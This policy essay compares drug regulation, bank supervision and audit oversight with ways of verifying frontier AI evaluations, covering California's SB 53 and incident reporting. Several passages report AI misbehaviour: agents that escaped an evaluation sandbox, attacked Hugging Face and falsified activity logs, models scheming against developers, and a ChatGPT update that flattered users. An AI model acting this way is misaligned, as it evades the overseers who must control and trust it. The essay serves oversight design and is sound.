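Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, in Illinois, once did more than a third of American toxicology testing. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an FDA pathologist, became suspicious of its rat study of the painkiller naproxen and visited the laboratory. Faulty watering equipment had soaked the cages in one room, and many animals had died. Technicians had replaced dead animals without recording it, and some bodies had rotted too badly to examine. The laboratory hid this in its reports, partly by inventing results. Regulators later rejected about 70 per cent of the laboratory's studies that they audited, and a jury convicted three former managers in 1983.

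The FDA's good laboratory practice rules, issued in 1978, require a laboratory to write a plan for each study and put one person in charge of the study. Staff must sign and date their entries, and any correction must leave the original entry readable. A quality unit separate from the study team checks the work. If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA will not consider its study.

The generic drug scandal of the late 1980s began with bribery. A company selling a copy of an existing drug had to show only that the copy reached the bloodstream as the original did, and the first copy on the market earned the most. Mylan, a manufacturer, suspected that FDA staff were favouring its rivals. It hired private detectives, who found evidence in an official's rubbish, and Mylan took the matter to Congress. Several FDA employees had accepted money or gifts from companies. Investigators then discovered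 that some companies had also cheated in their tests. Vitarine had put the branded drug Dyazide into its own capsules and submitted them as its copy, so the test results were genuine but came from the branded drug.

The FDA began inspecting factories more systematically before approving their products. It also made testing laboratories keep, for at least five years, samples of the exact drugs they had tested, so that officials could compare them with what the company sold. In 1992 Congress let the agency bar people and companies from the industry if they had been convicted of such frauds.

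In 2004, Dinesh Thakur, a manager at the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, checked the company's data at his superior's request. He found that the company had invented results for drugs sold in dozens of countries. He left and wrote to the FDA in 2005. Ranbaxy was supposed to test its drugs at intervals over many months to see how well they kept, but it had done some of these tests within days of each other. It had also kept samples in a refrigerator instead of under the conditions it reported. Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty in 2013, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

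By then Congress had told the FDA to choose which factories to inspect, American or foreign, based on risk. A 2012 law also treats a drug as unfit for sale if its factory delays or refuses an inspection. Ranbaxy was one reason for the changes, along with the deaths of patients given contaminated heparin, a blood thinner, from China.

A suspicious reader, a rival company and an employee first raised doubts about these frauds, and inspectors then found the proof. Routine inspection had not uncovered any of them. An AI regulator would therefore need to give outsiders and staff ways to report doubts, in addition to scheduling inspections.

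### How much inspection finds

The FDA said in 2025 that it carries out about 12,000 inspections a year in the United States and 3,000 abroad, covering food and medical devices as well as drugs. In recent years it has found serious faults in about one in ten drug-factory inspections. Across all its products, it has found them more than twice as often abroad as in the United States, even though it usually warned foreign factories in advance. In 2025 it said it would make more foreign visits without warning.

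Serious faults are less common at trial sites. The journalist Charles Seife reported in 2015 that the FDA had given its worst rating to about 2 per cent of the 644 trial-site inspections it carried out in 2013. But an earlier government review estimated that the agency inspected only about 1 per cent of sites. Some factories also go uninspected for years. In 2024 the Associated Press found that the FDA had not returned to about 2,000 of the drug plants the news agency examined, or about 42 per cent, since before the pandemic.

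Readers of medical journals seldom learn what inspectors found. Seife identified 57 published trials in which inspectors had found serious problems at a site, including false information in 22. Only 3 of the 78 resulting articles mentioned the problems. If an auditor finds a fault in an AI evaluation, the developer should have to correct the score in everything it has published.

An inspection can show that a company ran a test as reported, but not that it was the right test. Pfizer's early trials of torcetrapib could have passed even a perfect inspection, because the drug did improve cholesterol. A benchmark with faulty questions could pass one too.

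### The records behind an AI evaluation

To check a published AI score, an inspector would need the records below.

| Record | What it would let an inspector check | What developers usually publish |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | Whether the developer tested the model it released | The model's name, sometimes with a note that testers used an earlier version |
| Questions and prompts | What the testers asked, and whether anyone can repeat it | Everything for some public benchmarks; little for secret or dangerous tests |
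| Tools, surrounding software and computing limits | Whether the model had a fair chance to show its abilities | A general description |
| Full transcripts | Whether the model solved a task, refused it, cheated or met a technical fault | A few excerpts |
| Scoring code and graders' instructions | Whether the scores are right | Code for many public benchmarks, but rarely for the company's own tests |
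| Failed, repeated and discarded runs | Whether the developer chose its best result | Almost nothing |

Developers' reports also often don't explain how test results shaped the company's judgement of a model's dangers. OpenAI recommends that evaluation reports state which claim a test was designed to check and give evidence that the result is valid. Without that evidence, a low score on a dangerous task may mean only that the testers gave the model poor tools.

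The version of the model tested matters for the same reason as the capsules Vitarine tested. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation in the Chatbot Arena ranking and released a different version to the public. Meta had described its entry as experimental, but the ranking's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer. A developer could avoid doubts about which version was tested by keeping a copy of each tested model, as drug laboratories keep samples, and giving an outsider the copy's digital fingerprint.

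Government testers are beginning to write down good practice. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) guides evaluators through designing a protocol, writing the code, running the test, tracking the results and looking for errors. Drug laboratories follow similar written procedures, but no inspector visits AI developers to check whether they follow the document.

Missing runs are the hardest to find. Preregistration would help, and an inspector could also compare the list of runs with records of computer use. Suppose each run of a test takes 40 hours of computing and the developer lists three runs, or 120 hours. If the machines reserved for the test were in use for 400 hours, the developer has 280 hours to explain. The reason may be innocent, such as a crash, but the inspector would know to ask about those hours.

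The developer could also send an outsider a fingerprint of its logs every evening, so that an inspector could detect later changes. The fingerprint would not prove that the logs were accurate to begin with. AI agents have falsified activity logs, so the model under test must not be able to alter the logging system.

Being able to run the test again gives an AI inspector a great advantage over a drug inspector. The scores won't match exactly, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If a developer reports 30 successes on 200 tasks and the inspector gets 34, chance easily explains the difference. If the inspector gets 60, the setup or the model has changed, or the report is wrong.

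### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes four levels of assurance, which differ in how much an auditor takes on trust. At level 1, the best current practice as of January 2026, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At level 2 they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

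Auditors at levels 3 and 4 would make even fewer assumptions, and at level 4 they could rule out any deception large enough to matter. Nobody can yet audit at either level. Gross could see the dead rats at Industrial Bio-Test, but an AI auditor sees only what the company's computers display. A dishonest developer could connect the auditor to a safer model than the one its customers use. To rule that out, auditors would need reliable proof of which model is running on which machines.

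Under the proposal, each finding would also list the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. This is sensible, since a developer may change a model days after an audit. But customers would need to know when a finding had lapsed, so someone would have to keep a public register of current findings.

Auditors can also be careless or too friendly with the companies they audit, so the proposal calls for a body to check them, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. In 2023 its inspectors judged that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits reviewed. The board picks many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but the figure is still a reason not to treat an auditor's signature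 as proof. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) instead proposes that national authorities, such as AI safety institutes, accredit evaluators.

### Testing a developer's claims one at a time

Apollo Research tries to prove specific claims true or false rather than audit a whole company, which can become a review of paperwork. The claims concern "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developer to pursue goals the developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make with confidence. The table adds one way to check each claim.

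| Claim | One way to check it |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developer | Search training records for cases in which the model got a high score by evading a control |
| Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so | Repeat the tests and add new ones that the developer has not seen |
| The model never tried to do so while the company's staff were using it | Search the logs of internal use, after checking that they cover every place the model ran |
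| The developer would detect such reasoning | Plant examples in the logs and see whether the monitoring finds them |

A single transcript could refute the third claim, but no sample of transcripts could prove it. By the rule of three, a random sample of 3,000 sessions with no counterexamples would still leave a rate of 1 in 1,000 possible. An automated search can cover far more sessions, but its result depends on the fourth claim, so an assessor should test the monitoring first.

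The first claim requires records from training, which no test of the finished model can replace. Apollo Research wants outsiders to examine intermediate versions of the model, its practice tasks, the scores it received and how the developer responded to warning signs. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers all four at OpenAI, so it should show whether the method works with limited access.

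Checking a developer's specific claims makes disagreements easier to settle, because the developer has to commit to statements that evidence could contradict. But an assessor may overlook a danger that none of the claims mentions. Bank examiners are free to follow up anything that looks odd, and an AI assessor would need some of that freedom too.

### Who checks disclosures under California's SB 53

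California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to make such claims publicly. It follows an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called "trust but verify". The main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or have started to. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law), each company must publish a safety framework and comply with it. With each new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models.

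The law bans materially false or misleading statements about these subjects, except reasonable ones made in good faith, but it does not assign anyone to check that the tests took place. The framework must describe the company's approach to using outside assessors, but the law does not specify what they must examine. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and has no power under the law to enter a company or demand its transcripts. A company that redacts a published document must keep the redacted text for five years, but need not keep the test records that support it.

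Under California's SB 53, only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The largest developers earn that much within minutes or hours. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

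A campaign group, the Midas Project, made the first public allegation of a breach in February 2026. It accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for a model with high cyber abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required the extra safeguards only when a model could also work independently for long periods, though it admitted that the wording was ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). An inspector could not have settled this argument, because it was about what the company had promised. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* makes the fair point that developers write the standards by which others judge them. A regulator would need the power to reject a framework too vague to check.

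The state's later dispute with OpenAI is about access to records. In November California sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in, under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. These are only the state's allegations, but if they are right, it could not get basic records even after a serious incident, when its case for seeing them was strongest.

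Employees could fill part of the gap, as Thakur did at Ranbaxy. But SB 53's special protections cover only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. An engineer who noticed that someone had deleted failed test runs might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would protect that engineer for reporting a violation, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that broke no law.

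*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends SB 53 as a first step that produces evidence for later policy, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. It also says California needs a stronger system of evaluation and assessment. The defence is reasonable as long as the later steps follow, because a published promise gives an inspector something to check.

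A bill introduced on 7 December 2026 would add much of what is missing. Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, reports that it would also cover model development and more companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators, "actual enforcement" and a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. He supports it but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems.

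### Secrecy and inspection on the company's premises

Developers have good reasons not to hand over all these records. A thief who copied a model's weights would have the whole product, and transcripts from a biology test might help someone make a weapon. Evaluators have secrets too, such as their unpublished test questions, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*.

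But limited access weakens the evidence. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) finds that outside evaluators often get restricted access to the model, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term, so a developer and an evaluator can both claim to follow the code while disagreeing about what the evaluator may see.

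Drug companies also have valuable secrets, including manufacturing methods, and the FDA sees those of competing firms. Its inspectors read many of the records at the company's site, and federal law makes it a crime for them to reveal trade secrets. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly suggests that a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on the premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. They could search transcripts on the company's machines without taking copies away or moving the model's weights.

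The same proposal suggests using AI to summarise material that is too sensitive to share directly. If the developer chose the model and the files, the auditor would again be relying on the developer's account. The auditor should therefore choose the model and the instructions, and compare a random sample of the summaries with the originals on site.

Working on the premises does not remove every risk. A spy could bribe any of the extra people given access, and a private evaluator may have no legal protection if it reports a crime that it is contractually bound to keep secret. The law could give evaluators the same duties as government inspectors and protect them when they report to a regulator. It would also need to require developers to preserve their test records, because someone can quickly delete a computer file after an inspector arrives and before the inspector sees it.

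## Monitoring after release

Even honest records of a drug trial cannot reveal a side effect that none of its patients had. Most of the main trials behind new US drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to Medical Xpress' *Safety events common for pharmaceuticals and biologics after FDA approval* (2017). By the rule of three, if none of 1,000 patients suffers a particular harm, the harm could still affect 3 in 1,000 people. Trials also tend to leave out people who are frail, pregnant or taking several other medicines. Drug regulators therefore keep looking for harm after they approve a drug.

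### How often approved drugs turn out to have new risks

Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) followed 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Over a median of 11.7 years, 32 per cent had at least one safety event. The 123 events were 3 withdrawals, 61 new boxed warnings (the most serious kind on an American drug label) and 59 FDA safety announcements (Brennan 2017, *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*). Events were more common among drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline, which supports the disputed finding by Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn that deadlines lead to mistakes. They were also more common among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA usually grants on a surrogate endpoint.

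*Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* covers 52 cancer drugs approved from 2011 to 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 of them, and for half of those the first action came within about two years. Two drugs left the market for safety reasons. Some risks take far longer to emerge. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older estimate that a new drug has a 20 per cent chance of getting a boxed warning or leaving the market within 25 years.

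These studies count only the risks that regulators found and acted on, so worse monitoring would have produced lower figures. The few withdrawals in Downing's study suggest that the FDA seldom approves a drug it would later want off the market. But it often approves drugs without knowing about risks that doctors need to consider.

### Looking for a signal in reports

The oldest method is to collect spontaneous reports. Doctors and patients can tell the FDA about any reaction they suspect a drug caused. A company that learns of a serious reaction not listed on the label must report it within 15 days, whether or not it thinks the drug was responsible. The FDA receives about 2 million reports a year.

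Analysts look for patterns in these reports using disproportionality analysis. They check whether a reaction makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than for others.

| | Liver failure | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 480 | 500 |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Liver failure accounts for 4 per cent of reports about the new drug and 1 per cent of reports about other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio is 4. Under one common rule, analysts flag a ratio of at least 2 if there are three or more cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. Here, they would have expected 5 cases at the rate for other drugs but got 20, so they would investigate.

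The ratio does not measure the risk to a patient, because the reports do not show how many people took the drug. Twenty cases would be 1 in 500 among 10,000 users, but 1 in 500,000 among 10 million. The ratio can also change even if the drug's effect on the liver stays the same. Suppose a news story about rashes prompts 1,500 more reports of rashes from the new drug. The 20 liver failures are then 1 per cent of the drug's 2,000 reports, so the ratio falls to 1 and the signal disappears.

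Most adverse drug reactions are never reported to a regulator. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies of under-reporting in 2006 and found that a median of 94 per cent of reactions went unreported. Analysts could correct for this if the share were constant, but people report more reactions when a drug is new or in the news.

### Vioxx

Reports of side effects work best for unusual reactions that few people would have without the drug, and badly for common illnesses, as happened with the painkiller Vioxx. Merck began selling Vioxx in 1999 as easier on the stomach than older drugs. In a trial of about 8,000 people with arthritis, published in 2000, patients on Vioxx had several times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, which could have settled the question, and the FDA did not add the finding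 to the label until 2002.

In September 2004, Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx after a trial in about 2,600 people found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among those taking it as among those taking a placebo. The trial was testing whether Vioxx prevented growths in the colon. More than 80 million people had already taken the drug. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues later estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. The estimate is rough because it applies the risks seen in trials to the whole country. Waiting for reports would probably never have revealed harm on that scale, because a doctor whose elderly patient had a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

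### Required studies and searches of health records

The FDA can order a company to study a drug further after approval. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* reports that 97 of 110 drugs approved from 2009 through 2012 had at least one such requirement. Some requirements involve only laboratory work or the completion of an existing trial. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics* finds that for 37 of the same 110 drugs, including the widely used blood thinner apixaban, the FDA and the company had not specified any new clinical study.

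Many post-approval drug studies run late. Steven Woloshin and colleagues reported in 2017 that companies had completed only about half of such studies for drugs approved in 2009 and 2010, and had not started a fifth of them. A company already selling its drug has less reason to hurry than one still seeking approval, since an unfavourable result can reduce its sales.

After Vioxx, Congress told the FDA to search for harm actively. The FDA then built Sentinel, a network of insurers and health systems that hold the records of more than 100 million people. The FDA sends them all the same program, which they run on their own records. They return counts, so the patients' files stay where they are. Because the records list everyone who filled a prescription, analysts can calculate a rate of harm and compare it with the rate for another drug.

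Soon after the FDA approved the blood thinner dabigatran in 2010, it received a large number of reports of serious bleeding. A search of the network's records found that new users of the older drug, warfarin, bled about twice as often as new users of dabigatran. Doctors had probably reported bleeding in patients on dabigatran but taken it for granted in patients on warfarin. A larger FDA study in 2014 confirmed that dabigatran caused less bleeding in the brain than warfarin, but found that it caused more in the gut. The search of records corrected an error that more reports would have made worse, though such searches can also mislead because patients don't choose their drug or doctor at random.

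### What AI developers have to report

| Channel | What is reportable | To whom | How fast | Reports known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drug law | Serious reactions not on the label | FDA | 15 days | About 2 million a year, including voluntary reports |
| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if someone is in imminent danger | No public count; first summary due 1 January 2027 |
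| EU code of practice | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, property or rights, and serious security breaches | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The code does not require publication |
| Voluntary disclosure | Whatever the company chooses | The public | No deadline | Incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta |
| AI Incident Database | Harms found in news reports or submitted by the public | The public | No deadline | More than 1,000 |

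California's duty covers every developer of a frontier model, including those too small for the law's main requirements. The developer must report:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, if it leads to death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
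- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce it.

The law's whistleblower protections use a slightly wider definition. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, a theft of weights counts even if the only harm is damage to property. An employee could therefore be protected for reporting a theft that the company need not report.

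Jonathan Snow, an official at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing in August that the break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, Mission Local reported. No one was hurt, and the agents were taking part in an evaluation. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the evaluation as expressly excluded under the law. That reading is open to dispute, because the law excludes only tests designed to produce deception, and OpenAI's evaluation was designed to measure hacking. The agents had also falsified parts of their activity logs, but the state would still have had to show that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

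Under drug law, a company running a trial must tell the FDA within 15 days about a serious, unexpected reaction that it suspects the drug caused, or within 7 days if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening. An AI law could likewise require a report when a model being tested affects a system or person outside the test, but not each time a model fails a test.

OpenAI has asked for something close to this. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wants the law to cover models in training and evaluation, but only for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That would have covered the Hugging Face incident, but not agents that tampered only with OpenAI's own controls. In November the state government proposed wider incident reporting but had not settled the wording.

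The public will not learn much from the reports California already receives. They are exempt from the state's public records law, as the text on Counsel Stack shows. The annual summary will be anonymized, so readers will not be able to tell whether one developer has ten times as many incidents as another. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying.

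The European code has shorter deadlines. A developer that signs it agrees to file a first report within 2 days of learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious security breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The break-in would probably count as a security breach. It is less certain whether European law covers a model still in testing. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) cites research concluding that the AI Act covers models a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions, but notes that these duties remain undeveloped for models in use. The New York and Illinois laws also require incident reports, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), and New York's gives developers 72 hours.

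Most of what the public knows about AI incidents still comes from the companies. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta disclosed incidents of their own. In September Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed. Developers that have disclosed nothing may have had no incidents or may not have looked for them, so a regulator that judged companies by the incidents they disclose would penalise the more open ones.

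Public databases of AI incidents share the weaknesses of spontaneous drug reports. Stanford University's AI Index used the AI Incident Database to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. AI may have become more harmful, but people also used it more and journalists wrote about it more. The database covers all kinds of AI, so many entries don't involve frontier models.

### What usage logs can and cannot show

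A developer that runs its model on its own servers knows how often people use it, whereas a drug company does not know how often people take its drug. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, had conversations each week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the logs could not show how many of them later harmed themselves, or whether ChatGPT had made this more or less likely. Health insurers' records are better for finding harm because they contain both the prescription and a later heart attack, while a developer usually has only the conversation.

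The victim of an attack may also be unable to identify the model used. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, and announced on 16 July that an automated campaign had carried out more than 17,000 actions in a matter of hours. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own tests. If a criminal had used three companies' models for different steps, no single company's logs would have contained the whole attack.

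Privacy limits what outsiders can inspect. Ansari points out that monitoring individual requests affects users in a way that monitoring a training run does not. Some business customers also have agreements under which the developer keeps no record of their requests. Clio, a tool Anthropic described in 2024, uses an AI model to summarise conversations and group them, so that staff can study patterns without reading the conversations themselves.

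A regulator could build on this by copying Sentinel and sending every developer the same query, such as how many users sought help with a particular kind of attack and how many received it. Developers would return only counts. However, the insurers that answer Sentinel's queries have no stake in a drug's reputation, while an AI developer would be searching for faults in its own product. So an embedded evaluator would have to check that the query ran as written and covered all the logs, perhaps by planting conversations beforehand and checking that they were counted.

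The regulator would first need to define the harm. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that the software wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. The developer replied that a given score was equally accurate for both groups. Both sides used the same data but defined fairness differently, so more data would not have settled the argument.

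### Withdrawing a model

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can reverse a faulty change within days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users excessively. Users complained, and the company began to reverse the update on 28 April. Vioxx, by comparison, stayed on sale for more than five years. But the flattery was obvious to users, and a fault that appeared only in rare circumstances could have lasted much longer. Restoring an earlier version also helps only if that version lacks the fault.

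*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that developers keep independently verified plans for carrying one out. This power would depend on faster reporting, because under the present 15-day deadline the state could learn of an attack like the one on Hugging Face two weeks after it had ended.

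No authority can recall a model's weights once they are published. A drug recall also misses some pills, but patients use those up or they expire, while a copied model works indefinitely. The developer also has no logs to search when people run copies on their own computers. Ansari adds that controls on the platforms that host a model may still work after someone has removed its built-in safeguards. An authority could ask these platforms to take the model down, which would make it harder to find but would not affect existing copies.

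Monitoring drugs is useful partly because they harm people one at a time. The evidence from early Vioxx patients came too late for them, but it protected people who would have taken the drug later. If a model helped someone release a dangerous virus, the first confirmed case could be a catastrophe, so regulators would have to learn from near misses, as is done in aviation. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses from American pilots and air traffic controllers, who get some protection from penalties in return. AI developers could report agents that tried to leave a test environment and failed, or dangerous requests that got past one safeguard before another stopped them. California's current definitions exclude most of these, because three of the four require harm to have occurred.

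## How bank and drug regulators handle AI in their own fields

Banks use AI to catch fraud and answer customers, and drug companies use it to analyse trials. Their regulators already have the legal powers, money and staff that an AI regulator would have to acquire. If these regulators still struggle to check some kinds of AI, the cause must be mostly the technology or how they choose to use their powers.

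### The AI that American bank guidance leaves out

SR 26-2, the April 2026 federal guidance on banks' models, still covers older forms of AI, such as a program that estimates whether a borrower will default. It excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin announcing the guidance, gives only one reason for the exclusion, which is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

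They would also have fitted the guidance badly, because it defines a model as a method that turns data into "quantitative estimates". A bank can later compare a credit model's probability of default with actual defaults, but a chatbot's answer about overdraft fees is text, with no such estimate to compare.

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC promised to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, rather than issue rules. The request would impose no requirements on banks, and The Daily Record (2026) still described it as a plan in mid-June. The agencies had asked similar questions in 2021, when CFPB's *Agencies seek wide range of views* announced a request from five regulators that covered how banks manage the risks of AI.

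The OCC and the Federal Reserve now raise AI in every routine examination, including its use in lending and in checking customers' identities, though mostly to gather facts, according to a Reuters report cited by Tolomia (2026). *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October, American regulators were also asking whether banks use Chinese-developed AI and can control increasingly autonomous systems.

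The OCC then issued its own guidance for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on 4 November. It deals mainly with the generative and agentic AI that SR 26-2 leaves out. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, so the framework also applies to ordinary chatbots.

Its main principle is that a bank's controls should depend on how much harm a mistake could do, and not on how advanced the AI is. The OCC gives the example of a simple agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what a bank might write down before using a system:

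- what the system is and is not designed to do
- who can use it, and which data it can see
- what actions it can take
- when a person must review its work or suspend it.

These are sensible things to ask for, but the framework describes them as steps a bank "may" take and sets no enforceable standards. Banks usually follow such guidance closely anyway, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026). An examiner could therefore learn a lot about a bank's AI but would have trouble forcing a reluctant bank to test it.

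### State examiners and the case for existing tools

State supervisors acted before the OCC did. In September the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, which represents them, published a guide with questions for examiners to ask, documents to request and tiers for sorting AI by risk. State agencies supervise about 79 per cent of American banks (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*), and the oversight extends to financial technology companies (PYMNTS, 2026, *State Bank Regulators Give Examiners a Road Map for AI Oversight*). Most state-supervised banks are small, so the guide covers many that fall below SR 26-2's size threshold. These banks also have federal supervisors, but a small bank is likely to buy its AI from a vendor and have few staff who can question it.

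Patrick Harker, who ran the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia until 2025, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have some tools for making sure that banks' AI systems operate safely. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests its generative AI and who independently challenges it.

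Harker is right about much of an examiner's work. Even if an AI agent produces no number, an examiner can ask who is responsible for it, whether the bank has a list of all its agents, and whether anyone with the authority to stop it has reviewed it. But backtesting, the part of validation that gave supervisors evidence independent of the bank's opinion, needs a forecast. To test a chatbot in a similar way, someone first has to decide what counts as a wrong answer.

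American Banker's article also points out that the older guidance dealt with models one at a time, each with its own owner and validator. When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so a mistake can spread. Suppose a process has 20 steps and each is right 99 per cent of the time. If any mistake ruins the result and mistakes are independent, the process succeeds only about 82 per cent of the time (0.99^20). An examiner who validated each step separately could think the process is much safer than it is.

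### Canada and Britain include AI in their model rules

Canada has made the opposite choice to the United States. In September 2025 its bank supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, published a revised guideline on model risk, E-23. The guideline's definition of a model includes AI and machine learning, with no exception for generative AI. Banks and insurers are to keep an inventory of their models, rate each one's risk, and validate the riskier ones more thoroughly. The ratings depend partly on how much a model does without human involvement and how it could affect customers.

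In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles for model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to set capital. They define a model more broadly than SR 26-2 does because they allow qualitative output, so a chatbot's text can count as the output of a model. In November 2025, Singapore's central bank proposed guidelines that cover generative AI and AI agents.

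These rules show that the American agencies could have included generative AI despite its novelty, but not yet that including it works. Canada's guideline takes effect only on 1 May 2027, and a bank could list its chatbot in an inventory and give it a risk rating without learning how often the chatbot misleads customers. European supervisors also seem to expect some failures despite validation. Anand and colleagues report that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve their plans for recovering from serious disruption.

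### The FDA's seven steps for AI in drug applications

Drug companies use AI to choose patients for trials, analyse results and check the quality of their products. The FDA had received more than 500 applications and other submissions with AI components by 2023. In January 2025 it published a draft framework for deciding whether to trust an AI model's output.

One of the FDA's own examples concerns a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after taking it. The company now wants an AI model to pick out people at low risk, who could go home. It would work through seven steps:

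1. **State the question.** Which participants can safely go home after a dose?
2. **Define the context of use.** The company describes what the model will do and what other evidence will influence the decision. Here the model decides alone.
3. **Assess the risk.** This depends on how much influence the model has and how bad a wrong decision would be. Both are high, because someone wrongly sent home could die.
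4. **Write a plan.** The company sets out the data it will use, how it will test the model and how accurate the model must be.
5. **Carry out the plan.**
6. **Report the results**, including any departures from the plan.
7. **Decide whether the model is good enough** for this use.

If the model is not good enough, the company can collect more data, add safeguards or give the model less influence. For example, it might have a nurse examine each person before they leave. In another of the FDA's examples, an AI system inspects how full each vial of an injectable drug is, but the company also measures a sample of vials before selling the batch. A mistake could still hurt patients, but the risk is only medium because the company doesn't rely on the model alone.

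The company commits to a standard before it sees the results, as in a preregistered trial, and the FDA encourages companies to discuss the plan with its staff first. The FDA expects more evidence for riskier uses.

The framework does not cover AI that companies use to discover new drugs. The FDA can ignore how a company found a molecule, because trials will test the molecule. No similar check would protect the public if a frontier developer's tests were wrong.

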